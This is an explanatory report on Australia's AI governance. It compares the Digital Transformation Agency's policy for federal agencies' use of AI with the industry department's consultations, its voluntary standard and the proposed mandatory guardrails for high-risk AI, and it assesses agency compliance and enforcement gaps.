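# The Digital Transformation Agency's AI Policy and Australia's Wider AI Safety Agenda

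## How did Australia's AI safety agenda begin, and who is responsible for which part?

Australia's federal government has made AI policy in two areas since 2023. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises on government digital projects, is responsible for policy on how federal departments and agencies use AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the industry department) is responsible for policy on the rest of the economy, including the companies that build AI systems, the businesses that buy them and the people they affect. The DTA's work led to the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government (the DTA policy), which took effect on 1 September 2024. The industry department's work began in June 2023 with a public consultation called "Safe and responsible AI in Australia". It has since produced voluntary guidance, a proposal for mandatory rules that the government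 later dropped, and an AI Safety Institute inside the department.

### Who sets which rules

According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Artificial intelligence* page, the DTA coordinates policies on the safe and responsible use of AI by the Australian Public Service. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has a wider role. Its *Online Safety Act Review* (2024) submission describes the department as leading the coordination of government work on safe and responsible AI across the economy, while each portfolio remains responsible for its own legislation. The department therefore cannot itself rewrite laws that belong to other portfolios, such as privacy law, whose reform sits with the Attorney-General's Department.

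The two lines of work overlap. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources is itself a federal agency, and its *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* says that its own use of AI follows the DTA policy. More recently, the government created an AI Review Committee to advise agencies. The DTA's chief executive, Chris Fechner, chairs the committee, and the head of the AI Safety Institute, Kate Conroy, is a member, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government announces new AI Review Committee*.

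This report distinguishes between laws, binding policies and voluntary guidance. A law is an Act of Parliament, or a regulation that the government makes under one. It can bind companies and individuals, and courts or regulators can enforce it. The DTA policy is a binding policy, an instruction from the government to its own agencies. The Australian Government Architecture, an official catalogue of digital rules, lists it as mandatory for "non-corporate" departments and agencies, meaning those that are legally part of the Commonwealth. The policy puts no duty on private companies and does not by itself give citizens a right to sue. The government can also change it without going to Parliament. Nobody has to follow voluntary guidance, though a firm that expects a law may use it to prepare. The industry department also uses the word "mandatory", but for proposed rules that would apply to the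 whole economy.

The Digital Transformation Agency's AI policy and the wider AI safety agenda both start from Australia's AI Ethics Principles, eight voluntary principles that include fairness and accountability. The industry department developed them with Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO, and published them in 2019, according to the Department of Finance's introduction to a later framework for government AI. The principles describe what good AI should be like but leave each organisation to work out how to apply them. By June 2024 the industry department was reporting an "overwhelming view" among those it had consulted that voluntary compliance was no longer enough for high-risk uses.

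### The 2023 consultation

Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, released the department's discussion paper and a scientific report on generative AI on 1 June 2023. Husic said in *Safe and responsible AI* that Australia already had some safeguards and that the task was to find out whether they were fit for purpose.

The paper contained 20 questions, which the law firm Cornwalls reprinted in *Mind the Gap* (2023). The department asked which risks existing regulation did not cover, whether the government should ban some applications completely, and how to treat general-purpose systems such as large language models. It also asked for views on a "risk-based approach", in which an organisation's duties grow with the harm its AI could do, and whether this approach should be voluntary or compulsory. In two other questions, it asked whether public and private use of AI should be treated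 differently and how the government could further support responsible practice in its own agencies. The department defined AI broadly enough to include simple rule-based algorithms, and also covered automated decision-making where relevant. It excluded national security, intellectual property, effects on the labour market and purely military uses.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received 510 submissions and published 448 of them, according to its *Published responses*. Individuals were the largest single group, and the department reported in its summary that they made more than 20% of submissions. It also reported that 345 people attended virtual town halls and over 200 attended roundtables. Participants chose to take part, so the totals measure interest in the subject better than they measure public opinion.

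The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) summarises the views of those who made submissions. Nearly all of them wanted the government to act, and they broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough for systems that could cause harm. Submitters named at least ten areas of existing law that might need updating or clarification. For instance, it was unclear whether consumer law on misleading conduct applied to people who make deepfakes, and what remedies copyright law gave creators whose work had been used to train a model.

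A more fundamental complaint was that much of Australian law, including consumer law, offers redress after someone has suffered harm. That works poorly when an automated system can repeat an error thousands of times before a regulator acts. Many submitters therefore wanted *ex-ante* rules, which apply before a system reaches the public. The industry department later added that people who do not know they are dealing with AI may not know that it has harmed them, and so never complain.

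They disagreed about the legal form. Industry groups mostly preferred amendments to existing laws, or guidance from regulators on how those laws apply. Consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new legislation, perhaps an AI Act like the ones then under way in the European Union and Canada. Individual submissions varied more widely. The campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023) wanted compulsory regulation, a category of prohibited uses, and exemplary damages (a punitive award on top of compensation) for people harmed by government systems. Simcock and fellow legal academics asked for a law requiring human oversight of automated public-sector decisions that have serious consequences. auDA, which administers the .au internet domain, favoured a non-regulatory approach.

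Submitters widely supported the risk-based approach, but some warned that organisations would underestimate their risks if they assessed themselves, and that fixed risk categories suit general-purpose models poorly because nobody can list in advance everything such a model might do. "High-risk" also had no settled definition. The discussion paper had described it as having impacts that are "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", with surgical robots and self-driving cars as examples.

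### The interim response of January 2024

The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. Its central finding was that the current regulatory framework "likely does not sufficiently address known risks" from AI, and that existing laws likely fail to prevent AI-related harm before it happens. A later passage repeats this finding without the "likely", referring particularly to high-risk applications and to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The response sets out a risk-based approach, with obligations for "legitimate, high-risk settings", where harm may be hard or impossible to reverse, and as little interference as possible with everything else.

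Its most important listed action was to consult on mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. The government grouped the possible guardrails under testing, transparency and accountability. They included independent testing before and after release, public reporting on a system's limitations and the data behind it, and designated staff responsible for AI safety. The government would try to build on any binding rules a sector already had.

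Alongside this, the government set out three more immediate steps. The National AI Centre, a federal body that helps businesses adopt AI, would work with industry on a voluntary AI Safety Standard, because firms had complained that they could not navigate the many existing principles and frameworks. The industry department would work with industry to assess the merits of voluntary labelling and watermarking (embedding a signal that identifies material as AI-generated). A temporary expert group would advise on the guardrails. The government also pointed to privacy and online safety reforms already under way, and committed to carrying out the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI safety that Australia, the EU and 27 other countries had signed in Britain two months earlier.

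The government's wording was inconsistent on whether it would introduce mandatory rules. Early in the document, it said its immediate focus was considering *what* mandatory safeguards were appropriate and how to implement them. Later, it said the focus was *whether* they were appropriate at all. The formal action was to consult on "the case for and the form of" new guardrails, which left open whether they were needed. In his announcement of the same day, *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic also said that the government was "considering" them.

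The text of the government's January 2024 interim response commits it to a process and a direction, but not to any particular law. Several law firms read it as a stronger commitment. DLA Piper's *AI Regulation in Australia* (2024) treats it as confirmation that AI-specific laws were coming, and King & Wood Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* (2024) advises companies that regulation was on its way. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Australian Government announces mandatory regulation for high risk AI* (2024) goes just as far in its headline, although the article correctly describes a consultation.

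### How researchers and lawyers received it

Supporters and critics of the government's interim response agreed more than their tone suggests, because both saw that nothing binding had yet changed. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australian Government's interim AI response a sensible first step* (2024) welcomed the intention to spare research and development unnecessary burdens. In Cyber Daily's *Industry responds to government's AI consultation interim response* (2024), Geoff Webb of Monash University saw "a measured balance" between controlling risk and stifling innovation. *HTI welcomes the Govt's interim response to AI consultation*, from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, described the response as an important milestone because it admitted that current law was inadequate. It added that the government had not yet outlined any substantive change,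 and called for an AI Commissioner to give independent expert advice.

In *Is the Australian government doing enough to mitigate AI risks?*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh called the government's response "a little light and a little late". Walsh noted that the EU had begun drafting its rules in 2020, and objected just as much to Australia's funding, which was less than A$200 million so far and, by Walsh's estimate, about a twentieth of Britain's investment. RMIT University collected comments from academics including Nataliya Ilyushina, who spoke of an "unacceptable delay" in regulation, and Lisa Given, who thought the focus on high-risk settings was proportionate. Niusha Shafiabady of Charles Sturt University told Cyber Daily that the government was relying on industry's good faith where it needed enforceable rules, including compulsory watermarks on fake material.

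In LSJ's *How Australia can regulate high risk AI successfully*, Given argued that risk depends on context and not on the tool alone. Knitting needles, for example, are harmless at home, but airport security treats them as dangerous. Defining high-risk AI by a list of settings will therefore miss harmful uses elsewhere, and a temporary advisory group cannot keep the list current. The government seemed to accept that a temporary group was not enough when it funded a permanent advisory body in the 2024–25 Budget. It later scrapped the plan, as Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) recount in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*.

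The law firms focused on what the response left unclear for their clients. DLA Piper saw no mention of a dedicated regulator and wondered whether the rules would be enforced by one body or by several, which might be inconsistent. King & Wood Mallesons found the response "light on detail" because it was unclear which systems the guardrails would cover, how duties would be divided between developers and deployers, and whether Australia would ban anything. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer liked the combination of targeted obligations and voluntary guidance, but noticed that the expert group's remit did not expressly include updates to existing laws. This was a real gap because submitters had found fault with ten existing laws.

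### What the government promised about its own use of AI

The interim response contains little about the government's own use of AI. It notes that submitters had urged the government to be "an exemplar". It lists related initiatives that the work on guardrails would take into account, including the AI in Government Taskforce, which was developing policies, standards and guidance for the public service, and a joint effort by federal, state and territory ministers towards a consistent approach to government AI. It also notes that the voluntary standard for business would complement work on "a similar framework for government use of AI". None of the actions in the response was a rule for federal agencies.

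The remark about a similar framework comes closest to a promise of the DTA policy, but it is ambiguous. It may equally refer to the taskforce's work or to the national framework for the assurance of AI in government, whose initial version the ministers agreed in February 2024. Either way, the government was describing work already in progress.

That work began before the response. The DTA issued interim guidance on tools such as ChatGPT in July 2023, before the public consultation had closed. Global Government Forum's *Australia issues guidance on how public servants can use AI in government* (2023) describes the guidance as the government's first attempt to limit how officials use these tools. In September ministers announced the taskforce, with 18 staff on loan from 11 agencies (Digital Transformation Agency, 2023). One motive, according to InnovationAus' *Taskforce created to set public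 service guardrails for AI*, was to avoid another Robodebt, the automated scheme that had unlawfully raised debts against welfare recipients. The taskforce finished on 30 June 2024. When the Digital Transformation Agency (2024) released its policy six weeks later, it said the taskforce's outputs had "directly informed" the new rules.

The DTA policy grew from separate work on AI in government and did not carry out a commitment made in January 2024. The work was never completely separate, because the industry department led the taskforce jointly with the DTA, and the DTA described the taskforce's work as building on the department's discussion paper, among other initiatives.

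Officials later tied the government's role as an exemplar more closely to the AI safety agenda. The interim response had grouped its next steps under four headings: preventing harm, strengthening laws, working internationally and maximising the benefits of AI. The industry department's submission of June 2024 also listed four streams of action, which it described as "in line with" that response. One of them, however, was now "ensuring government is an exemplar", and it included the taskforce. The Department of Finance went further and called the exemplar role "a crucial element" of the safe and responsible AI agenda.

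## What does the DTA policy require of agencies, and is it working?

Since 2024, the DTA policy has required federal agencies to name an official accountable for implementing it and to publish a statement about their use of AI. Nearly every agency that must publish a statement has done so, often late and often in vague terms. Version 2.0 adds checks on individual uses of AI, but most of these become compulsory only on 15 December 2026, and it is too early to know how well they will work.

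### Version 1.1: an official and a statement

From 1 September 2024, version 1.1 of the policy applied to all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, including government departments and bodies such as the Australian Taxation Office. It encouraged, but did not require, corporate Commonwealth entities, which are legally separate from the Commonwealth, to follow it. It did not apply to the defence portfolio or the national intelligence community. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025) includes in that community the security service ASIO, the foreign intelligence service ASIS, and the intelligence functions of the Australian Federal Police and the Department of Home Affairs. The police and Home Affairs must still follow the policy in their other work. Version 2.0 has the same scope.

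Agencies had 90 days, until 30 November 2024, to name an accountable official. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA's) *Standard for accountable officials*, the official was accountable for carrying out the policy but not for the agency's individual uses of AI. The official also had to tell the DTA about any new high-risk use the agency identified. The DTA's *Enable and prepare* let agencies decide whether to use a risk matrix, so an agency that never looked for high-risk uses would have none to report.

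The second duty was to publish a transparency statement by 28 February 2025 and review it every year. The statement had to cover the agency's compliance with the policy, how it monitored its AI systems and how it protected the public. Under a supporting standard, agencies were also asked to give their reasons for using AI and to classify their uses by type and area of work.

The rest was optional. The DTA strongly recommended basic AI training for all staff and suggested that agencies consider joining a pilot of a method for assessing AI projects.

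### Version 2.0: checks on individual uses

Version 2.0 of the policy took effect on 15 December 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* gave agencies six months to settle a strategic position on AI adoption and communicate it to their staff. The position must emphasise how the agency can find and take up opportunities for AI, so the first new duty to start promotes AI more than it restrains it.

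The other duties are closer to safety rules. Agencies must name an accountable owner for each in-scope use and keep an internal register of these uses. The DTA's *Preparedness and operations* adds compulsory training for all staff, ways for staff and the public to report safety concerns, and a process for handling AI incidents. An incident can be an injury, a disruption to critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights, or harm to property or the environment. The DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* covers the checks on each use.

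| Duty | Compulsory from | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable official | 30 November 2024 | Yes |
| Transparency statement, reviewed yearly | 28 February 2025 | Yes |
| Strategic position on AI adoption | 15 June 2026 | Yes |
| Owner for each in-scope use | 15 December 2026 | No |
| Internal register, shared with the DTA every six months | 15 December 2026 | No |
| Responsible-use practices and incident handling | 15 December 2026 | No |
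| Training for all staff | 15 December 2026 | No |
| Threshold test for new uses, and impact assessment if in scope | 15 December 2026 | No |
| Same checks for existing uses | 30 April 2027 | No |

The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) says all remaining requirements take effect in December 2026, but agencies have until the end of April 2027 to deal with AI they already use. It encourages them to act earlier where they can.

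The threshold for the detailed duties is in the policy's appendices, on a page that begins with the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*. A use of AI is in scope if it meets any one of five criteria:

1. Its use, misuse or failure could cause "more than insignificant harm" to people, organisations or the environment, or to rights that a cultural group, such as First Nations peoples, holds in common.
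2. It will materially influence administrative decisions that affect any of these.
3. Members of the public might interact directly with the AI or its outputs, or feel a significant impact from them, without human review.
4. Its design involves personal or sensitive data, or security classified information.
5. The DTA has directed agencies to treat it as an elevated risk.

The fourth criterion alone covers a great deal of government work, because most services to individuals involve personal data. Incidental uses such as grammar checkers are out of scope unless they meet one of the criteria. For a general-purpose product like Microsoft Copilot, an agency can assess each use separately, or treat the product as a single use and apply the rules for its riskiest application. In every case the agency makes the first judgement itself, and some submitters had warned about this kind of self-assessment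 in 2023.

### An example: sorting benefit claims by urgency

Suppose a department wants a tool to read benefit claims and sort them by urgency, while staff continue to decide each claim. It first has to establish whether the tool is AI. The DTA uses the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate an output. A model trained on past claims meets this definition, but a handwritten rule that puts every homeless applicant first does not, so the policy would not apply to the rule.

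If the tool is AI, staff must assess it against the five criteria during the design phase and document the result. It meets the fourth criterion because it reads personal data. It probably also meets the first, since a wrong ranking could leave someone without money for weeks. The second is arguable, because the tool affects when staff make a decision more than what they decide, but meeting one criterion is enough. The department could run an early experiment without applying the policy, provided the experiment harmed nobody, created no privacy or security risk and did not commit the department to going ahead. A trial on invented claims might qualify, but one on real claims probably would not.

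The department then begins an impact assessment, using either the DTA's tool or an internal process that is at least as strict. According to the DTA's *Basic information*, an assessing officer completes the assessment and coordinates the process. A separate approving officer must also be recorded, and the use case owner is responsible for ensuring the assessment is done. The assessment gives the AI tool an inherent risk rating, which ignores any safeguards, and a residual rating, which takes them into account. For example, staff might ask whether the model ranks people lower when they write in poor English, and decide to check a sample of low-ranked claims by hand. They must finish the assessment and apply the agreed safeguards before the AI tool goes live.

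Approval depends on the tool's inherent risk rating. For a medium-risk tool, the department need only consider whether a board or senior executive should oversee it. A high-risk tool must have that oversight, and the accountable official must receive the reasons for the rating, the proposed safeguards and the remaining risks. If the department decides to deploy the tool, the official must also notify the DTA. The DTA's *Standard for accountability* describes this notice as "not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case".

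The owner enters the tool in the department's register, along with its purpose, the criteria it met, both risk ratings and the date of the latest assessment. The department must then monitor the tool regularly and update the assessment after any material change, such as a decision to let the ranking trigger automatic approvals. A high-risk tool also needs a formal review at least once a year.

Version 1.1 would have required almost none of this. The department would have had an accountable official, who would have notified the DTA if the department had happened to identify the tool as high-risk. Its transparency statement would have covered the tool in general terms. Even under version 2.0, the department does not have to list the tool in its public statement. Claimants gain a way to report concerns about AI, but probably only those who know or suspect that the department is using it will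 do so.

The closest real case is the Department of Veterans' Affairs, an exempt agency that publishes a statement voluntarily. In February 2026 it disclosed that it uses AI to analyse the text of claim responses while staff remain responsible for decisions, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*. Services Australia, which runs most welfare payments, says it does not use AI to process claims.

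### The framework, the standard and the plan

Three other documents support the DTA policy. Federal, state and territory ministers released the national framework for the assurance of AI in government in June 2024, as a common approach to applying the AI Ethics Principles to government systems. The DTA's assessment tool is for applying the same principles to a single federal project. Twenty-one agencies volunteered to test a draft of the tool between September and November 2024, according to the DTA's *Testing an impact assessment tool for AI use cases*.

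The technical standard of July 2025 gives agencies detailed practices for designing, building and running AI systems. The DTA wanted to promote safe AI "without stifling adoption", as its official Lucy Poole put it in GovTech Review's *DTA releases new AI technical standard* (2025). Version 2.0 of the policy only "strongly recommends" the standard, but agencies must record in their registers whether they have applied it fully, partly or not at all, so the DTA will be able to see which agencies have not applied it.

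The AI Plan for the Australian Public Service (the APS AI Plan), launched on 11 November 2025, mainly aims to get officials to use more AI. It gave the DTA the job of updating the policy and leading the new AI Review Committee. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* to the plan, every agency should appoint a Chief AI Officer in 2026 to "drive adoption". At the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the companies regulator, the accountable official has also taken on this role, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*. That executive is now responsible both for increasing the use of AI and for making sure the agency follows the rules on it.

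### What the transparency statements reveal

Almost 40% of the agencies bound by the policy missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing an AI transparency statement, according to InnovationAus' *Dozens of agencies miss major AI transparency deadline*. Only 55 had published one by the following Monday. The Digital Transformation Agency was partly at fault. It admits in its *Standard for AI transparency statements* that it did not manage to notify a small number of bodies until 26 March, almost a month after the deadline. Two of them, which set accounting and auditing standards, complied the next day.

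Publication is now nearly complete. By June 2026, 112 of the 126 agencies on a public service list had published statements, 11 were exempt and three had yet to publish. These figures come from *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, a tracker by ANU Cybernetics at the Australian National University that checks the statements daily.

The situation seems worse in two academic studies. For *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) began searching for statements in August 2025, first as a member of the public might and then agency by agency. They found 110, some of them voluntary. In November, the DTA told them that it counted 92 bodies as bound, and they understood that it considered all of these compliant. One of the 92 was a health agency that had closed in 2014. They also listed 30 other bodies that might be bound but for which they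 could find no statement.

That figure of 30 overstates the breaches because it includes the Reserve Bank and the National Disability Insurance Agency, which are corporate entities and so have no duty to publish. But some of the researchers' doubts were justified. They had found no statement from the Net Zero Economy Authority, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, a central list last updated in March 2026, includes it among the bodies with mandatory statements. The policy also has a gap, because the disability agency can choose whether to follow it even though the agency's decisions affect many vulnerable people.

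Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, found 101 transparency statements and 72 bodies without one in November 2025. They started from a list of bodies almost twice as long as the DTA's, so most of those 72 are probably not in breach of the policy.

The evidence on content is less favourable to the DTA. Weatherall and colleagues read all 110 statements and found:

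- 14 said the agency did not use AI, and in another five the researchers could not tell.
- 11 did not say that the agency had appointed an accountable official.
- 14 did not address human oversight, including seven from agencies that were using AI.
- 19 repeated or paraphrased the DTA's own wording on public impact, without saying anything specific.

The last problem began with the DTA's standard, which had a single item for uses where the public might interact with AI, or be significantly affected by it, without human review. The Treasury said it had no such uses. As Weatherall and colleagues point out, that could mean that the public never encounters its AI, that the effects are minor, or that they are significant but a human is involved. IP Australia was far more informative, explaining that the public can use its fully automated tool for checking trade marks.

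Pan and colleagues found some mention of monitoring in 92% of statements, while Weatherall and colleagues found that very few described a monitoring or evaluation process. Both findings can be right because Pan's team counted any sentence on the theme. An agency can promise that humans will review AI outputs without explaining who reviews them or how often they step in. Pan's team also found that about a quarter of statements did not discuss effects on the public.

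Pan and colleagues also found the statements hard to read. The median statement was only 498 words long but required roughly a university reading level. An AI model separately graded the statements on plain language, and none passed for simple wording. That result deserves less weight, because the model marked agencies down for words as ordinary as "prepare" and "assess", and other government documents scored almost as badly.

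The university's tracker recorded 436 changes between November 2025 and June 2026, so agencies do revise their statements. Some revisions are substantial, such as the table the Department of Social Services added in early 2026, which listed most of its new duties as "in development", according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. Others come late, such as when the Prime Minister's department replaced a statement dated 28 February 2025 with one dated 1 May 2026, two months after its annual review was due. The APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet* did not record that change until September.

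The DTA has fixed some of the faults that researchers identified. Its central list makes the statements much easier to find, and its current standard covers public interaction and significant public impact separately. The DTA has not adopted the researchers' proposal that agencies also say which decisions they automate without human involvement.

### Who enforces the policy?

No regulator enforces the DTA policy. The DTA receives notices from agencies and will receive their registers, but the policy gives it no power to fine an agency or stop a project. It publishes links to agencies' transparency statements but "does not validate or endorse" them. A member of the public would also struggle to enforce the policy in court because, as Weatherall and colleagues explain, Australian judges are reluctant to overturn a decision because it breached policy. *Most Australian government agencies aren't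 transparent about how they use AI*, an article from the same research centre, ADM+S, calls the disclosure duty "binding in theory but toothless in practice".

The DTA argues that agencies need common rules they can adapt to their size and experience with AI. It says the staged dates allow for these differences, and that the policy complements laws that already bind agencies, such as privacy law. Poole says the update provides "guardrails that enable agencies to safely innovate". She also defended the first transparency statements, telling Information Age that agencies only had to give an overview and that this would help build public trust. Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test* reported that developers, auditors and advocates for privacy and disability rights were still concerned, because they could not assess AI's effects in areas such as disability support and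 tax compliance from the statements.

Flexibility is a reasonable argument for letting a small tribunal and a large department organise their checks differently, but a weaker one for having no consequences when either skips them. Most of the new duties will also be harder for outsiders to verify than the statements were, because agencies share their registers with the DTA but do not have to publish them or their impact assessments.

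A law could close part of this gap. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme recommended legal reform to create a consistent framework for automated decisions in government services. Ministers listed such a law as a priority in July 2026, but it is still pending. A narrower change will take effect first, on 10 December 2026, when bodies covered by the Privacy Act, including many federal agencies, must begin publishing information about automated decision-making in their privacy policies.

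The proposed law could also reach systems that the DTA policy misses. The Tax Office's statement, which Pan and colleagues quote, excludes "rules-based analytics" from what it counts as AI, and the DTA's definition supports that exclusion. Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging annual tax figures, a fixed calculation that involves no inference. If an agency proposed the same scheme today, the scheme would probably not count as AI, so neither version of the DTA policy would require an impact assessment.

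## What were the guardrails of September 2024, and how does the DTA policy compare with them?

On 5 September 2024, four days after the DTA policy took effect, the industry department published two documents for the wider economy. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard gave organisations ten guardrails, or duties, that they could adopt straight away. A proposals paper set out ten almost identical guardrails that the government was considering making compulsory for high-risk AI. Version 1.1 of the DTA policy covered very little of either list. Version 2.0 compares well on accountability and risk management, but it requires agencies to do much less for the people their AI affects than the proposed rules would have.

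### The voluntary standard

In the National AI Centre's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), the ten guardrails asked an organisation to:

1. make someone accountable for its AI, and have a strategy and staff training
2. identify and reduce risks, and keep reassessing them
3. protect its AI systems and check the quality and origin of their data
4. test systems before use and monitor them afterwards
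5. make sure people can oversee a system and step in
6. tell people when it uses AI to make decisions, deal with them or generate content
7. give people a way to challenge how it uses AI and what results
8. share information with the other organisations that build or use the system
9. keep records that would let outsiders check its compliance
10. consult the people a system affects, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

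The standard was open to every Australian organisation but mainly addressed "deployers", those that supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. Most deployers buy their AI from someone else, so the guardrails came with advice on what to ask of suppliers. The standard created no new legal duties. *The 10 guardrails*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presented adoption partly as a way to make any future regulation easier to meet.

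### What would have counted as high-risk?

The compulsory version would have applied only to high-risk AI. In the proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the department suggested identifying it by principles. An organisation would consider whether its use of AI could harm:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
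- a person's legal position or reputation, or affect them in a similarly significant way
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law.

It would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm might be. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it affects access to work and could discriminate. A rostering system might be high-risk if, for instance, it ignored an employee's caring duties. A tool that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be.

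The European Union and Canada had chosen lists of high-risk uses instead. A list gives firms more certainty, but it can cover harmless uses within a listed field and miss new high-risk uses outside it. The department asked whether Australia should add a list and whether it should ban some uses.

One weakness of the principles was that an organisation could consider how well its safeguards worked when judging severity, so a firm confident in its safeguards might have concluded that the guardrails did not apply to it. Version 2.0 of the DTA policy is stricter on this point because it bases the extra oversight of high-risk uses on the risk *before* safeguards.

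The department treated general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, differently because nobody can foresee all their uses. It proposed applying the guardrails to every model that people could use or adapt for a variety of purposes. Developers would also have had to test these models for dangerous capabilities. If they were training the most advanced models with potentially dangerous capabilities, they would have had to disclose the training runs to the government.

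The paper was inconsistent about which models the category should cover. In one passage the department described it as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" models, but its definition would also include small and fairly weak ones. The department asked whether a technical threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 computing operations, would work better.

### The tenth guardrail and the three legal routes

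The first nine guardrails were closely aligned in the two documents. The tenth voluntary guardrail covered consulting affected people, whereas the mandatory one would have required a conformity assessment, a check that the organisation had met the other guardrails. Developers would have had to complete this assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market and repeat it periodically. Retraining a system, or changing it in a way that affected compliance, would have required a new assessment. The organisation would have received a certificate it could show the public.

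The department had not yet decided who would do the assessments. It suggested that developers might assess themselves, or that an outside firm, a regulator or another government body might do it. A certificate that a company awards itself is much weaker evidence of safety than an independent one, so the value of certification depended heavily on that decision.

It had not chosen a legal route either. There were three options:

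- **Amend existing laws one by one.** Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and each could deal with harms in its own field. But reform would be slow and uneven, and checks before release would be possible only where a law already allowed them.
- **Pass a framework law.** Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, but the duties would be enforceable only after it had amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would apply their existing penalties.
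- **Pass a single AI Act.** The duties would be enforceable in their own right, and an independent AI regulator would oversee them. Sectors whose own laws were already as strict, perhaps including medical devices, could be exempt.

The options differed mainly in whether the law could cover the companies that build AI. Many Australian laws apply to a business that uses a product but not to the product's developer. A framework law would have kept that limitation, while an AI Act could have removed it. The department did not name a preferred option, but its analysis favoured the Act because it thought good drafting could solve most of the Act's problems. Setting up a regulator would still have taken money and time.

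### The expert group and the submissions

The temporary expert group that the government promised in January 2024 advised on the proposal. Its members included the legal scholars Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson, and Bill Simpson-Young of the research institute Gradient. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) credits the group with leading the proposal's development, while the Department of Industry, Science and Resources says it developed the guardrails "in consultation with" the group. ADM+S may have overstated the group's role, since three of its own researchers were members. The group endorsed the proposal's central premise that AI differs enough from other software to need its own rules.

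The consultation closed on 4 October 2024, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). Several prominent submitters were favourable. In its *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, supported compulsory rules that apply before harm occurs and saw flexibility as a benefit of defining risk by principles. AusPayNet, a payments industry body, gave general support in its own *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) called the consultation paper "thoughtfully prepared".

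Among academics, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, agreed with the government that current laws and the systems for enforcing them were not fit for purpose. Reddy, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Response to proposals paper on introducing mandatory guardrails for AI*, supported a risk-based approach, particularly in fields such as healthcare, policing and financial services.

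Others worried about how much the rules would cover. The technology industry body AIIA (2024) wanted a "whitelist" of beneficial uses that would never count as high-risk, starting with cybersecurity. It argued that defenders rely on AI against increasingly sophisticated attacks. That is a good reason not to delay security tools, but an exemption based on purpose could be too broad, because software that monitors staff for security reasons can also influence decisions about their jobs. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* made no recommendations but asked for a clearer definition of general-purpose AI. These few submissions show what people disagreed about, but not how opinion divided across all 275.

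### The guardrails and the DTA policy, duty by duty

The table compares the proposed mandatory guardrails with both versions of the DTA policy. Most of the duties in version 2.0 become compulsory on 15 December 2026.

| Proposed mandatory guardrail | DTA policy 1.1 | DTA policy 2.0 | How 2.0 compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability: publish roles, policies and details of training | Accountable official and public statement; training optional | Adds an owner for each in-scope use and compulsory training | Broadly matches |
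| 2. Risk: identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Tell the DTA about any new high-risk use identified | Impact assessment and safeguards before launch, with later updates | Goes further, as it also covers lower-risk uses |
| 3. Data: secure it, check its quality and legality, disclose its sources | No specific duty | Assessment considers privacy and security | Falls short |
| 4. Testing: test against set measures, then monitor | Describe monitoring in the statement | Monitoring compulsory; technical standard only recommended | Matches on monitoring, falls short on testing |
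| 5. Oversight: ensure qualified people can understand the system and intervene | No specific duty | Assessment asks how staff will keep control | Falls short |
| 6. Disclosure: tell people about AI decisions and interactions; label AI content | General public statement | General public statement | Falls short |
| 7. Challenge: let people contest outcomes, with enough information to do so | No specific duty | A way for the public to report safety concerns | Falls short |
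| 8. Supply chain: share information on risks and incidents | No specific duty | Suggests asking vendors about updates | Falls short |
| 9. Records: keep technical records for authorities | No specific duty | Written assessments; register shared with the DTA every six months | Matches in part |
| 10. Conformity: certify compliance before release | No specific duty | Agency assesses itself; no certificate | Falls short |

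Version 2.0 is strongest on how an agency organises itself and weakest on what the agency owes to outsiders, including people affected by a decision and anyone who might check its work independently.

Several of the gaps arise because agencies only have to answer questions on a subject. The Australian Government's *Artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* measures each use against the AI Ethics Principles, not the guardrails. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Human-centred values* section of the tool, staff explain how the decision-maker will keep the final say where appropriate, and what records of their reasoning they will keep. A careful agency could achieve as much this way as under the fifth guardrail, but nobody outside would see if a careless agency gave a thin answer.

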